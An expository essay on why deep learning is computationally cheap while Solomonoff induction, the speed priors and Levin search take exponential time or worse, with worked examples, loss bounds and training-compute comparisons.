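# Why Deep Learning Is Cheap and Solomonoff Induction Is Not

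## The question and the ideas it rests on

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and predicts the next item by a weighted vote. Deep learning, the practical method behind present-day language models and image classifiers, adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside an artificial neural network until the network's outputs fit the data. Both methods use examples to make predictions about new cases, but they differ greatly in how much computation they need. People train neural networks every day, while no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction.

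In January 2026 the researcher Zach Furman described a puzzle raised by this difference. He wrote that even the most efficient versions of Solomonoff induction take exponential time or worse. His example was speed induction, which penalizes programs for running slowly as well as for being long. Deep learning needs only a reasonable amount of computation. If it nevertheless does something similar to Solomonoff induction, its efficiency must come from an insight we do not yet have.

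Others besides Furman link Solomonoff induction to deep learning. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a mostly critical survey of the theory, writes that researchers now regularly suggest it could help explain modern deep learning, and lists six papers from 2024 and 2025 that do so.

### Programs and their lengths

A program here is a string of bits that makes a fixed, idealised computer print something. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine with a finite table of rules and an endless tape to write on. Some of these Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine from a description of it. We choose one universal machine as the fixed computer and call it the reference machine. The length of a program p, written |p|, is the number of bits in p.

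The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and stop. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the idea with two numbers of a thousand digits each. The first consists of one thousand 9s, and a loop of a few dozen characters prints it. The second is random and far more complex, because any program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole number.

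A string's complexity depends on the machine used to define it. Someone could build a machine that already stores a long random string and prints it on a one-bit command. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translator program of fixed length, so the complexities that two given machines assign to a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. Rathmanner and Hutter also regard the native instruction set of an ordinary processor as a fairly unbiased choice. Sterkenburg is less satisfied, because if we fix the string first and choose the machines afterwards, the two complexities can differ by any amount. The theorem allows this, since its constant depends on which machines are chosen. The complexity of one short string therefore means little unless the machine is specified, but the choice of machine matters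 less and less per bit as the data grow.

### Prediction by weighing every program

Solomonoff's central quantity is a number M(x) for every string x, usually called the Solomonoff prior. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

M(x) = sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The weight 2^-|p| has a simple meaning. If we toss a fair coin |p| times, the chance that the tosses spell out exactly the program p is 2^-|p|. So M(x) is the probability that the reference machine, running on random bits, prints something that starts with x. (The sum counts each program only up to the last bit that the machine needs to read in order to print x. Otherwise a program would count again with every string of junk added to its end.)

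To predict the next bit b after x, divide:

probability of b after x = M(xb) / M(x),

where xb is the string x with b added at the end.

In a simplified example, only two programs have output that begins with the ten bits 0101010101. Program A prints "01" over and over and is 12 bits long. Program B prints "01" five times and then prints 1s forever, and the extra instructions make it 20 bits long. Their weights are 2^-12 and 2^-20, so A counts 256 times as much as B. A prints 0 next and B prints 1, so the ratio gives 0 a probability of 256/257, or about 99.6 per cent. If the next bit is 1, A no longer matches the data and drops out of the sum. B then has all the weight, so every later bit is predicted to be 1 with certainty.

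The full sum includes countless programs besides A and B, and some of them print the ten bits and then nothing more. Suppose we include one of these, also 20 bits long. It adds to M(x) but to neither continuation, so the two probabilities become 256/258 and 1/258, which add up to less than 1. The full M has the same shortfall, so it is only a "semimeasure" and not a probability distribution. Solomonoff also described a way to rescale M so that the probabilities add up to 1.

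Leike connects the definition with two old maxims. Shorter programs get more weight, in the spirit of Ockham's razor, and every program that fits the data stays in the sum, following Epicurus's advice to keep all explanations consistent with the observations. Solomonoff induction averages over all these programs instead of using only the shortest, although in a case like the one above the shortest program almost entirely determines the result.

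### What M guarantees

The case for M rests on a theorem about its log loss. If a predictor gave probability q to the bit that arrived, its log loss on that bit is -log2(q). The loss is 0 if q was 1, 1 bit if q was 1/2, and 10 bits if q was 1/1,024. The theorem bounds M's total loss over the whole sequence by the total loss of any computable predictor plus a constant. The constant depends on that predictor's complexity, but not on the data or the sequence's length.

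The proof uses the fact that M's predictions are ratios. When we multiply them along a sequence x, everything cancels except M(x), so M's total loss on x is at most -log2 M(x). Suppose the endless alternating sequence 010101... is the data. Program A prints all of it, so M of any initial stretch is at least 2^-12, and M's total loss never exceeds 12 bits. An argument that Leike gives also limits the number of wrong guesses. A wrong guess means that M assigned the true bit a probability of at most one half, so each wrong guess at least halves M(x). Since M(x) never falls below 2^-12, there can be at most twelve wrong guesses.

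The same step works for a competitor q that gives probabilities instead of certain guesses. M(x) is at least 2^-K(q) times the probability that q gives to x, up to a fixed factor, where K(q) is the length of the shortest program for q. Taking logarithms turns the factor 2^-K(q) into an extra loss of K(q) bits. The result requires no assumption about the source of the data, which makes it much stronger than the circular claim that a preference for short programs works well if the world runs on a short program.

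A system that trains a neural network as the data arrive, and predicts each item before seeing it, is a computable predictor. Its program consists of the network's layout, the training code and a seed for the random numbers, all of which can be short. By the theorem, M's total loss can exceed the system's only by about the length of this program, however large the network is. The theorem does not limit how much the network's loss can exceed M's.

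The guarantee bounds the total error, but M's predictions can remain slightly uncertain for a very long time. Leike notes that on a computable sequence, M's probability for the correct next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. The example shows why. "Alternate for exactly a million bits, then switch" is a short program because a million is easy to describe, so M has to assign a little probability to a switch at that point and at every other easily described point further on.

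The second concerns simplicity. Sterkenburg proves the bound for any weighted mixture of predictors. The mixture's excess loss over a given predictor is at most -log2 of that predictor's initial weight. Any scheme that gives every computable predictor some positive weight therefore has a guarantee of the same form, with different constants. He argues that the guarantee holds because M always gives a string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that a rival gives it, and he doubts that Occam's razor adds anything. He has a point about the theorem, but someone who expects short programs to be the relevant competitors has a reason to want small constants for those.

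### Why no program computes M

We can approximate M(x) from below. We run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and whenever one of them prints x, we add its 2^-|p| to a running total. The total climbs towards M(x), but we can't tell how much is still missing. A short program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may print x at the next step or may run forever without printing anything, and Turing showed that no general method tells these cases apart. The predictions are harder to approximate than M itself, because each is a ratio of two values of M, and the estimated ratio can rise or fall as both estimates grow. Sterkenburg gives a proof that no algorithm can even approach the predictions steadily from below.

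An argument going back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963 shows that a cleverer definition would not help. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by writing down, at each step, a bit that the predictor considers no more likely than the other. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step. The sequence is still computable, because a program can generate it with a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions. So every computable predictor fails completely on some sequence that another program predicts perfectly, and a method that succeeds on all computable sequences cannot be computable.

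Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. Leike treats Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for learning, incomputable but still worth measuring other methods against. Sterkenburg thinks we should conclude that there is no universal prediction method. Nobody disputes that a usable version must give something up. The best-known attempts are the speed priors, which discount slow programs.

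### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Practitioners also call them weights, but "parameters" avoids confusion with the weights of programs. The input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters and adds up the products. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer's results are the output. Once all the parameters are fixed to a list of values w, the network computes one function, f_w. The parameter-function map is the rule that assigns f_w to w.

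An important difference between parameters and programs is that a tiny change to one parameter changes the network's function slightly, while changing one bit of a program may leave its output unchanged or ruin it. There is no useful sense in which the new program is "a little" different.

Training needs a measure of how badly the network does, its loss. For examples with inputs x_1 to x_n and correct answers y_1 to y_n, a common choice is the mean squared error,

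L(w) = (1/n) × sum over i of (y_i - f_w(x_i))^2.

Language models, which predict the next fragment of a text, use the same log loss as the theorem about M.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by small steps. At the current w it works out, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Then it moves all parameters at once a short distance in the direction in which the loss falls fastest:

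new w = old w - (step size) × gradient of L at old w.

A network with a single parameter shows how gradient descent works. Let f_w(x) = w × x, and let the only example be the input 1 with the correct answer 2, so that the loss is (2 - w)^2 and its slope is -2 × (2 - w). At w = 0, the loss is 4 and the slope is -4. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves w to 0.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56. The slope there is -3.2, so the next step moves w to 0.72 and lowers the loss to about 1.64. Further steps bring w closer to 2. A real network has a slope for each of its millions or billions of parameters, and its loss surface is far less regular than this parabola. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

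This procedure uses only the slope at the current point and doesn't list candidate functions to compare them. Neither of the loss functions above includes program length or favors a simple function over a complicated one with the same error.

### Polynomial and exponential time

Computer scientists judge a method by how the number of steps it takes grows with the size of the problem, n. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows like a fixed power of n, such as n^3. In exponential time, it multiplies with every unit added to n, as with 2^n. At n = 10 the two are almost equal, at 1,000 and 1,024 steps. At n = 100, n^3 is a million steps, which a computer that does a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. But 2^n is about 1.3 × 10^30 steps, which would take the same computer some 40 trillion years.

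There are 2^L bit strings of length L, so the number of candidate programs to search grows exponentially with length, doubling with each additional bit. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, and few interesting programs are that short.

### The argument in four premises

We can now use these terms to state Furman's reasoning as an explicit argument. In that argument, "universal induction" means any method designed to learn every computable regularity, or every efficiently computable one. Solomonoff induction and the speed priors are examples.

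1. Explicit universal induction, the kind that someone has written down as a weighing of or search through programs, is exponentially slow.
2. Deep learning is cheap.
3. Deep learning does something like universal induction.
4. Nothing already known explains how it can do that cheaply.

Therefore deep learning embodies an insight that we lack.

Furman presented the third premise as a hypothesis, and his conclusion depends on it. His main evidence is that researchers who examined the insides of trained networks found procedures that look like small algorithms. He also qualified the fourth premise. He granted that part of the answer is familiar, since gradient descent uses only local information, while a search through programs has to consider all of them. But he thought we would then need to explain why such a local method finds good solutions so often. He tentatively suggested that simpler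 programs lie on the way to more complex ones.

The argument has a weakness in its third premise, which relies on the vague words "something like". On a strict reading, deep learning has the same breadth that makes explicit universal induction take so much compute. This would strongly support the conclusion, but it is hard to establish. A looser reading, on which networks tend to find fairly simple rules in the kinds of data that people give them, is much easier to support. But deep learning may then be solving an easier problem, and no hidden insight is needed to explain why that takes less compute. The first two premises also need care because they compare amounts of compute, which requires a common scale. An amount that is exponential in the length of the program to be found can't be compared directly with one that is polynomial in the number of parameters.

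Each of the four premises gets a test of its own below, starting with the price of universal induction once running time counts.

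## What universal induction costs when running time is counted

M ignores running time. A program that prints the data after a trillion years has the same weight in M as an equally long program that prints them at once. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), Schmidhuber objected that M therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His remedy starts from a search procedure that Leonid Levin published in 1973, which is also the easiest example of how exponential running time arises.

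### Levin search

Levin's procedure solves inversion problems, in which we are given a function g that is quick to evaluate and a value x, and want to find some y with g(y) = x. In factoring, for example, g multiplies two numbers, x is the product and y is the pair of factors. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), Levin presented the procedure in the same paper in which he identified the NP-complete problems, the hardest of the problems whose solutions are quick to check.

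Levin search runs every program and checks each output with g. It works in phases because a program might never stop, and the programs after it would then never run. In phase i, each program p of length at most i runs from the start for 2^(i-|p|) steps. Phase 1 gives one step to each of the two one-bit programs. Phase 2 gives them two steps each and gives one step to each of the four two-bit programs, for a total of 8 steps, and phase 3 takes 24.

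There are 2^L programs of length L, and each gets 2^(i-L) steps, so every length uses 2^i steps. Phase i covers i lengths and takes i × 2^i steps. The total for the first k phases is

T = 1×2 + 2×4 + 3×8 + ... + k×2^k.

To find a formula for T, subtract T from 2T. The last term of 2T, k × 2^(k+1), has no partner in T, and each power of two from 2 up to 2^k is left over once with a minus sign:

T = k × 2^(k+1) - (2 + 4 + ... + 2^k) = 2^(k+1) × (k - 1) + 2.

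For k = 3 this gives 34, which is indeed 2 + 8 + 24.

The factor k - 1 comes from treating every bit string as a program. If no program is the beginning of another, the shares 2^-|p| add up to at most 1, and a phase takes at most 2^i steps. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) states the resulting guarantee. If some program p solves the problem, Levin search solves it in at most 2^|p| times the time p needs, including the time to check p's answer. Computer scientists call the search optimal because the factor 2^|p| does not grow with the size of the problem. That factor is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10^30 for a 100-bit program.

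Levin himself stressed in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022) that this notion of optimality completely ignores constant factors. He reasoned that since people do find proofs and laws of nature, we must have some efficient and fairly universal guessing algorithms built in. Furman reaches a similar conclusion about neural networks.

### Two ways to charge for time

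A program that needs t steps to print x finishes in phase i if t is at most 2^(i-|p|). Taking logarithms turns this condition into

|p| + log2 t ≤ i.

The left side is the program's Kt value. Adding one bit to the program's length raises this value as much as doubling its running time. Kt(x) is the lowest value among all programs that print x. Unlike K(x), it is computable, because we can run the phases until x appears.

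Schmidhuber turned this schedule into a prior. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) he postulated that all the strings that take more than t steps to compute, even by the most efficient way of computing everything, should together have a prior probability inversely proportional to t. Each phase costs roughly twice as much as the one before, so each should get half the probability. The resulting speed prior, S_Fast, is

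S_Fast(x) = sum over all phases i of 2^-i × (sum of 2^-|p| over the programs p that print x in phase i).

A program p first prints x in phase i, where i is roughly |p| + log2 t, and adds 2^-i × 2^-|p| to this sum. It prints x again in every later phase, adding half as much each time, so the later phases together double its contribution. The program's weight is therefore about 2^(-2|p|)/t. Length counts twice because a longer program first prints x in a later phase and also gets a smaller share of that phase.

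Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that counts length once:

S_Kt(x) = sum of 2^-|p| / t over all programs p that print x.

In S_Kt, each program's weight is 2 raised to minus its Kt cost. S_Kt satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate in the sense that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. If one program prints the first n bits of the data in f(n) steps, the programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) together make up a negligible part of the sum as n grows. Filan and colleagues knew of no other priors with both properties.

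An example shows how much the choice of prior can matter. Two new programs, again called A and B, have both printed the data so far but disagree about the next bit. A is 20 bits long and needs 2^10 steps. B is 15 bits long but needs 2^30 steps, about a billion.

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^-20 | 2^-15 | B counts 2^5 = 32 times as much |
| S_Kt | 2^-30 | 2^-45 | A counts 2^15 = 32,768 times as much |
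| S_Fast | 2^-50 | 2^-60 | A counts 2^10 = 1,024 times as much |

If A and B were the only programs, M would give B's bit a probability of 97 per cent, while S_Kt and S_Fast would give A's bit more than 99.9 per cent. A's lead is smaller under S_Fast than under S_Kt because its five extra bits count against it twice.

We can use the same numbers to calculate how long Levin search takes to find these programs. It reaches A in phase 30 and B in phase 45. By the formula above, 30 phases take about 6 × 10^10 steps, or one minute at a billion steps a second, and 45 phases take about five weeks. Running A alone takes a microsecond, and nearly all of the minute spent finding it goes to running programs that print something else.

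### How well the speed priors predict

The argument that bounds M's log loss also applies to the speed priors. If a program p prints the sequence, the total loss is at most |p| for M, |p| + log2 t for S_Kt, and 2|p| + log2 t for S_Fast. Here t is the time p takes to print the data so far, so t grows with the data.

Suppose a 20-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n^2 steps. Printing a million bits takes t = 10^12 steps, so log2 t is about 40. The total loss is then at most 20 bits for M, 60 for S_Kt and 80 for S_Fast. The same limits apply to the number of wrong guesses. Ten times as much data raises the limits for S_Kt and S_Fast by less than 7 each. Filan and colleagues proved that both speed priors make only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that some program computes in polynomial time.

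S_Kt has a tighter loss bound than S_Fast on noisy data. Let the data be n tosses of a fair coin. The best possible prediction gives each outcome a probability of one half, for a log loss of n bits. A program that prints these tosses generally has to contain them, so it is about n bits long. S_Kt therefore gives the sequence a weight of roughly 2^-n divided by a polynomial, and its loss is at most slightly more than n bits. S_Fast counts the program's length twice, so the same argument only limits its loss to about 2n bits. That bound is useless, because a predictor that ignores the data and always assigns a probability of one half loses only n bits.

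For S_Kt, Filan and colleagues extended the good result to every source whose probabilities are estimable in polynomial time, meaning that a polynomial-time computation can approximate them to within a constant factor. Their proof builds a decoding machine that lays out all sequences of length n as intervals side by side on the line from 0 to 1, each as wide as the probability of its sequence. The machine reads a program's bits as the binary digits of a point on that line. Once the digits confine the point to a single interval, the machine prints that interval's sequence. Specifying an interval of width q takes at most about log2(1/q) + 2 digits, so a sequence of probability q has a program of about that length, and the machine runs in time polynomial in n. S_Kt therefore gives every sequence at least its true probability divided by some polynomial in n.

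The expected log loss of S_Kt therefore exceeds that of a predictor who knows the source by an amount D that grows only like log n. The bound extends to other ways of scoring, such as counting errors. If the informed predictor makes L errors on average, S_Kt makes at most 2D + 2√(LD) more. With a noisy source, L can grow in proportion to n. The excess is then of the order of √(n log n), so the excess per guess approaches zero as n grows. Filan and colleagues have not proved such a bound for S_Fast and suspect that none holds.

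### How long they take to compute

To compute S_Fast(x), we run the phases in order and add up the contributions of the programs that print x. After k phases, the remaining contributions total at most 2^-k. Without knowing anything about the source of the data, we can therefore keep the relative error to at most ε by stopping as soon as 2^-k falls below ε times the sum so far.

The stopping rule takes effect within exponential time. Every n-bit string has a program about n bits long that lists it, so S_Fast(x) is at least 2^-2n divided by a polynomial in n, and k never needs to go much beyond 2n. The phases up to that point take about 2^(2n) steps times a polynomial in n. For 100 bits of data, this bound is at least 10^60 steps.

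The same procedure does much worse on S_Kt. A program of more than k bits may need only as many steps as it takes to read its own bits. In the worst case there are 2^(k+1) such programs of length k + 1, each with a weight of 2^-(k+1)/(k+1), and together they contribute 1/(k+1). The weight still missing after k phases may therefore shrink only in proportion to 1/k. S_Kt of an n-bit string can be as small as about 2^-n, so we may need about 2^n phases and a number of steps exponential in 2^n, which is called doubly exponential time. For ten bits of data, this means over a thousand phases and more than 2^1000 steps.

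These figures are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so better algorithms may exist. Filan and colleagues did not know how far the gap between their upper and lower bounds can be narrowed. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) looks for a speed-up on quantum computers. It considers a restricted S_Fast that admits only programs exactly as long as the data and stops after n^2 rounds. By the paper's count, an ordinary computer needs on the order of n^4 × 2^n steps for this. The count assumes that testing a program in round i takes only about i steps, whereas Levin's schedule would allow 2^(i-n). A quantum counting algorithm reduces the factor 2^n to 2^(n/2), which is still exponential. At n = 100, the factor falls from about 10^30 to about 10^15. The paper conjectures that the problem is as hard as counting the solutions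 of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. If so, an exponential speed-up would be very surprising.

### A sequence that defies the predictor

Filan and colleagues used a version of Putnam's argument that tracks running time to prove that no algorithm can approximate any of these priors in polynomial time.

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm approximates S_Kt to within a fixed relative error. We can use it to build Putnam's sequence by always writing down the bit to which the algorithm assigns the lower probability. Producing n bits takes n calls to the algorithm, so the sequence is computable in polynomial time. The loss bound still holds under the approximation, so a predictor that uses the algorithm should make only about log n errors on these n bits. But the sequence is constructed so that this predictor is wrong on every bit, which is a contradiction, so no such algorithm exists.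 The proof for S_Fast compares probabilities instead of counting errors. The loss bound limits the total shortfall in the probability of the correct bits to about log n, but on Putnam's sequence this shortfall grows in proportion to n.

The proof uses only one property of the speed priors, that they make few errors on every polynomial-time sequence. Any other predictor with this property must therefore also take more than polynomial time, even if it is not defined in terms of programs.

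The same thing happens with larger classes. Putnam's original argument covers the class of all computable predictors. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, considers a smaller class, the primitive recursive predictors, which are roughly those whose loops all have a limit fixed before they start. Such programs always finish, and a machine can list them. He builds a computable predictor whose average error on any sequence is eventually no worse than that of any predictor on the list. He also proves that no primitive recursive predictor can do this, so his own predictor is outside the class.

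### Where the exponential sits

S_Fast takes only polynomial time on any sequence that some program computes in polynomial time. This is consistent with the theorem about defying sequences, which does not determine how long S_Fast takes on ordinary, well-behaved data.

The proof uses the stopping rule. Say that a program p prints the first n bits in f(n) steps. Its weight alone makes S_Fast at least 2^(-2|p|)/f(n). We can then stop after about

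k = 2|p| + log2 f(n) + log2(1/ε)

phases, because what is missing has become small enough by then. With the formula for k phases, the number of steps is about 2^(2|p|) × f(n)/ε, times a factor that grows like k. The program p does not change as more data arrive, so 2^(2|p|) is a constant, and the rest is polynomial in n.

To make a prediction, we also need S_Fast for the data followed by the wrong bit. That string also has a short program, which runs p until n bits have appeared, then prints the wrong bit and stops. Encoding n takes about 2 log2 n extra bits. Since S_Fast counts length twice, these bits lower the weight by a factor of n^4, so the computation time rises by the same factor and remains polynomial.

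This is consistent with the previous result. Computing each bit of the sequence that S_Fast fails to predict requires evaluating S_Fast, which is slow, so no fast program generates the sequence.

The speed priors therefore take exponential time or worse in the worst case, but in the favourable case S_Fast takes time that is polynomial in the amount of data and exponential in the length of the program. Suppose again that p has 20 bits and prints n bits in n^2 steps. Approximating S_Fast for the first 1,000 bits to within 10 per cent takes up to about 2 × 10^21 steps, or some 70,000 years at a billion steps a second. Doubling the amount of data roughly quadruples the running time, and so does adding one bit to the program. Adding ten bits, hardly more than one typed character, multiplies it by about a million. Polynomial time therefore doesn't make S_Fast practical here, but it means that any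 comparison with deep learning has to explain how a network could avoid a running time that grows with the complexity of the rule behind the data.

The favourable case also requires data without noise. Texts and photographs contain many accidental details that no short program can predict, and a program that prints such data exactly has to encode them. Its length |p| therefore grows with the data, which makes the factor 2^(2|p|) exponential in the amount of data.

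S_Kt, which can handle noise, gains less from easy data. The weight of p guarantees that S_Kt is at least 2^-|p|/f(n), but the part not yet computed after k phases may shrink only like 1/k. The number of phases can therefore reach about 2^(|p|+1) × f(n)/ε, and the number of steps is exponential in the number of phases. This improves on doubly exponential time but is still exponential in the length of the data.

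| Prior | Data with a guarantee of few extra errors | Time in the worst case | Time on a polynomial-time sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | any computable source | incomputable | incomputable |
| S_Kt | sources estimable in polynomial time, noisy or not | at most doubly exponential, more than polynomial | at most exponential |
| S_Fast | noise-free sequences computable in polynomial time | at most exponential, more than polynomial | polynomial, with a factor of about 2^(2\|p\|) |

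Filan and colleagues suggest a more general construction that would mix probabilistic sources directly, giving less weight to those that take longer to compute. The loss bounds would carry over. The researchers leave open how much computation such a mixture would require.

### Limits fixed in advance

A predictor can run in polynomial time if we limit the length and running time of its programs in advance. Vovk (1989), in *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, constructed such a predictor for sequences with a sufficiently simple source. As Filan and colleagues describe his theorem, we first choose two functions. One limits how many bits of a program the machine may read when it evaluates a string of length n, and it may grow only logarithmically. The other limits the number of steps and must be polynomial. A single polynomial-time predictor then succeeds on every source within both limits.

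This is computationally feasible because a length limit of 2 log2 n bits leaves only about 2^(2 log2 n) = n^2 programs to consider. At n = 1,000, the limit is about 20 bits and there are about a million programs.

The amount of data needed now grows exponentially with the length of the rule. A 100-bit rule fits under the limit of 2 log2 n only when n exceeds 2^50, or about 10^15 observations. We could raise the limit by 100 bits from the start, but then there would be 2^100 times as many programs. Filan and colleagues object that the choice of limits is arbitrary, since for any polynomial time limit there are larger polynomials, and the predictor has no guarantee on sources that need the larger ones. S_Kt requires no such choice. The defying sequence shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable for a predictor that runs in polynomial time.

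*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also sets a time limit first, but instead of predicting the data in full, its learner only has to label each item in a stream of T items, for example as spam or not spam. An unknown process generates the items, and the paper assumes nothing about it except that a program could simulate it within a fixed polynomial time limit. The true labelling rule belongs to a known class of limited flexibility, measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of items that rules from the class can label in every possible combination. Voitovych and colleagues give one algorithm, which they liken to Levin search, that works for all such processes. The algorithm's share of wrong labels tends to zero as T grows, at a rate that depends on the length of the shortest program that simulates the process within the time limit. For a fixed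 VC dimension, it runs in polynomial time if it can call a routine that finds a rule in the class consistent with given labels.

Their algorithm relies on a universal distribution that can be sampled with little computation. We can picture sampling as tossing coins to write a program, running it up to the time limit, and taking whatever it prints. Predicting the next item is harder, because it requires samples that begin with exactly the data seen so far, and blind draws almost never do. Voitovych and colleagues show that this prediction problem really is hard under a standard assumption from cryptography. Their learner avoids it by predicting only the labels, not the items.

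### An exponential hidden in a constant

Hutter's algorithm from 2002 shows how far one can push the running time down on paper. It starts from any correct algorithm for a problem, however slow, or from a formal specification of the problem. Three routines then share the computer:

- The first uses 10 per cent of the time to list all proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof establishes that some program solves the same problem within a stated time bound, the routine adds the program and its bound to a list.
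- The second, also with 10 per cent, evaluates the time bounds on the list for the input at hand. It divides its time among them in the manner of Levin search.
- The third has the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest known bound for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches whenever a better program turns up.

For every program p that provably solves the problem within a time bound t_p, the total time on an input x is at most

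5 × t_p(x) + d × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. For large inputs the algorithm is thus at most about five times slower than the fastest program with a proof, provided that the time bound itself is quick to compute. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n^3 steps, and a known method takes a constant times n^2.81. If a method with n^2 log n steps exists and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm already matches it up to the factor 5 and the added constant, although nobody knows what the method is.

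The constant c contains 2^(proof length + 1). A proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 typed characters, makes c larger than 10^302 steps. Hutter calls the constants tremendous and warns that they can make statements about asymptotic speed misleading. The list of proofs doesn't depend on the input, so the algorithm can reuse it for later inputs and run most of the c steps only once.

Hutter's algorithm, run on the slow procedure for S_Fast, would eventually find any faster procedure that is provably equivalent, but the defying sequence rules out one that takes polynomial time on all data.

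Hutter's result also changes how we should view the choice between the short program B and the fast program A. He proved that for any computable function, one program is both nearly the shortest that provably computes the function and, in the sense of his time bound, nearly the fastest. It consists of the shortest description of the function and the search routine, which adds only a fixed number of bits. Short programs therefore need not be slow in the long run, though their startup time may be astronomical.

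In practice, Levin search has done better than these constants suggest. Hutter notes that researchers have solved some rather difficult machine learning problems by applying it carefully. Later researchers added a learned model to choose which programs the search tries first.

### What would remove the exponential

A conditional theorem identifies estimating time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity as the step that makes running time grow so quickly with program length. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys results on a time-bounded form of Solomonoff induction. The data come in m blocks of n bits each, generated by a randomised program of s bits that runs within t steps. The learner should predict the distribution of the next block to within an error of ε, except at a fraction δ of the positions. Suppose a fast randomised algorithm could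 estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity well enough to distinguish strings that have a short, fast program from strings that have no short program at all. Then the learner could make these predictions in time polynomial in all of these quantities, including s.

This would require considerable data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem requires n^2 × s × ε^-6 × δ^-5 blocks, which comes to 10^13 observations for single-bit blocks, a 100-bit source, and ε and δ both equal to 0.1. With the same values, Solomonoff induction without a time limit needs about s/(ε^2 × δ) blocks, or 10^5. Both amounts grow in proportion to s, whereas the running time of the searches above includes a factor of 2^s or more.

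A preference for short, fast programs does not by itself require trying them all. But it is hard to tell quickly whether such a program produces the data, and a fast method would break the cryptography that secure communication depends on.

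## The cost of training a network set against the cost of program search

The second premise, that deep learning is cheap, seems odd given the electricity bills of AI companies. To make sense of it, we need to measure training a network and program search in the same unit. We can use arithmetic operations, counting each addition or multiplication as one step of a program.

### The price of a training run

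For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of the cost of training:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, explains the factor 6. A prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradient takes about four more, for a total of about six. If training goes through the text several times, its tokens are counted once for each pass.

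The guide's example is the original transformer, the 2017 design behind present-day language models. That network had 213 million parameters, but about 62 million of them form lookup tables that need no arithmetic, which leaves about 150 million. It was trained on 25,000 tokens in each of 300,000 steps, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. Multiplying 6 by the 150 million parameters and the 7.5 billion tokens gives about 7 × 10^18 operations.

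In September 2026, Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A computer that does a billion operations a second would need about 16 billion years to do that many. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives a newer and higher figure, almost 10^27, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits that figure to the New York Times. All such figures are rough because the companies publish few details of their training. For Grok 4, Epoch AI had to rely on vague public statements from xAI.

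### What the same computation buys a program search

5 × 10^26 is about 2^88.7. Levin search completes 81 phases in that many steps, according to the formula for k phases. By then it has found every program whose length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most 81. A program that needs 2^40 steps (about 18 minutes at a billion steps a second) can therefore have at most 41 bits, or about five typed characters.

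| Training run | Operations | Phases of Levin search | Longest program with 2^40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10^19 | 57 | 17 bits |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 76 | 36 bits |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 81 | 41 bits |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | almost 10^27 | 82 | 42 bits |

Between the first and last GPT models in Internazionale's figures, training computation grew more than fifty million times. The same increase would have let Levin search reach programs 25 bits longer.

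Errors in the estimates hardly matter, because the search gains so little from extra computation. If the figure for Grok 4 were ten times too high or too low, the number of phases would lie between 78 and 84. An operation on a modern chip handles numbers of 16 bits or so and does more than one step of a simple machine, but even if it were worth a thousand steps, the search would complete only 91 phases. If no program is the beginning of another, each phase takes less computation and the count rises from 81 to 87.

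The 41 bits are also an overestimate for text. A terabyte has 8 × 10^12 bits, so a program that prints one bit per step needs about 2^43 steps to print it, which leaves 38 bits for the program's length. Since no program that short prints a real collection of text, the search would have to look for programs that predict the text and test each one on much of the data, which would take further computation.

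### How much a network learns

The number of parameters in a network limits what it can store but is a poor measure of what it has learned. Ten billion parameters of 16 bits each take up 160 billion bits, compared with 41 bits for the program. But they take up just as much space before training, when they are random numbers that a short program with a seed can generate. Many different settings of the parameters also compute the same function. For instance, we can swap two units in a layer, together with all their connections, and the outputs stay the same.

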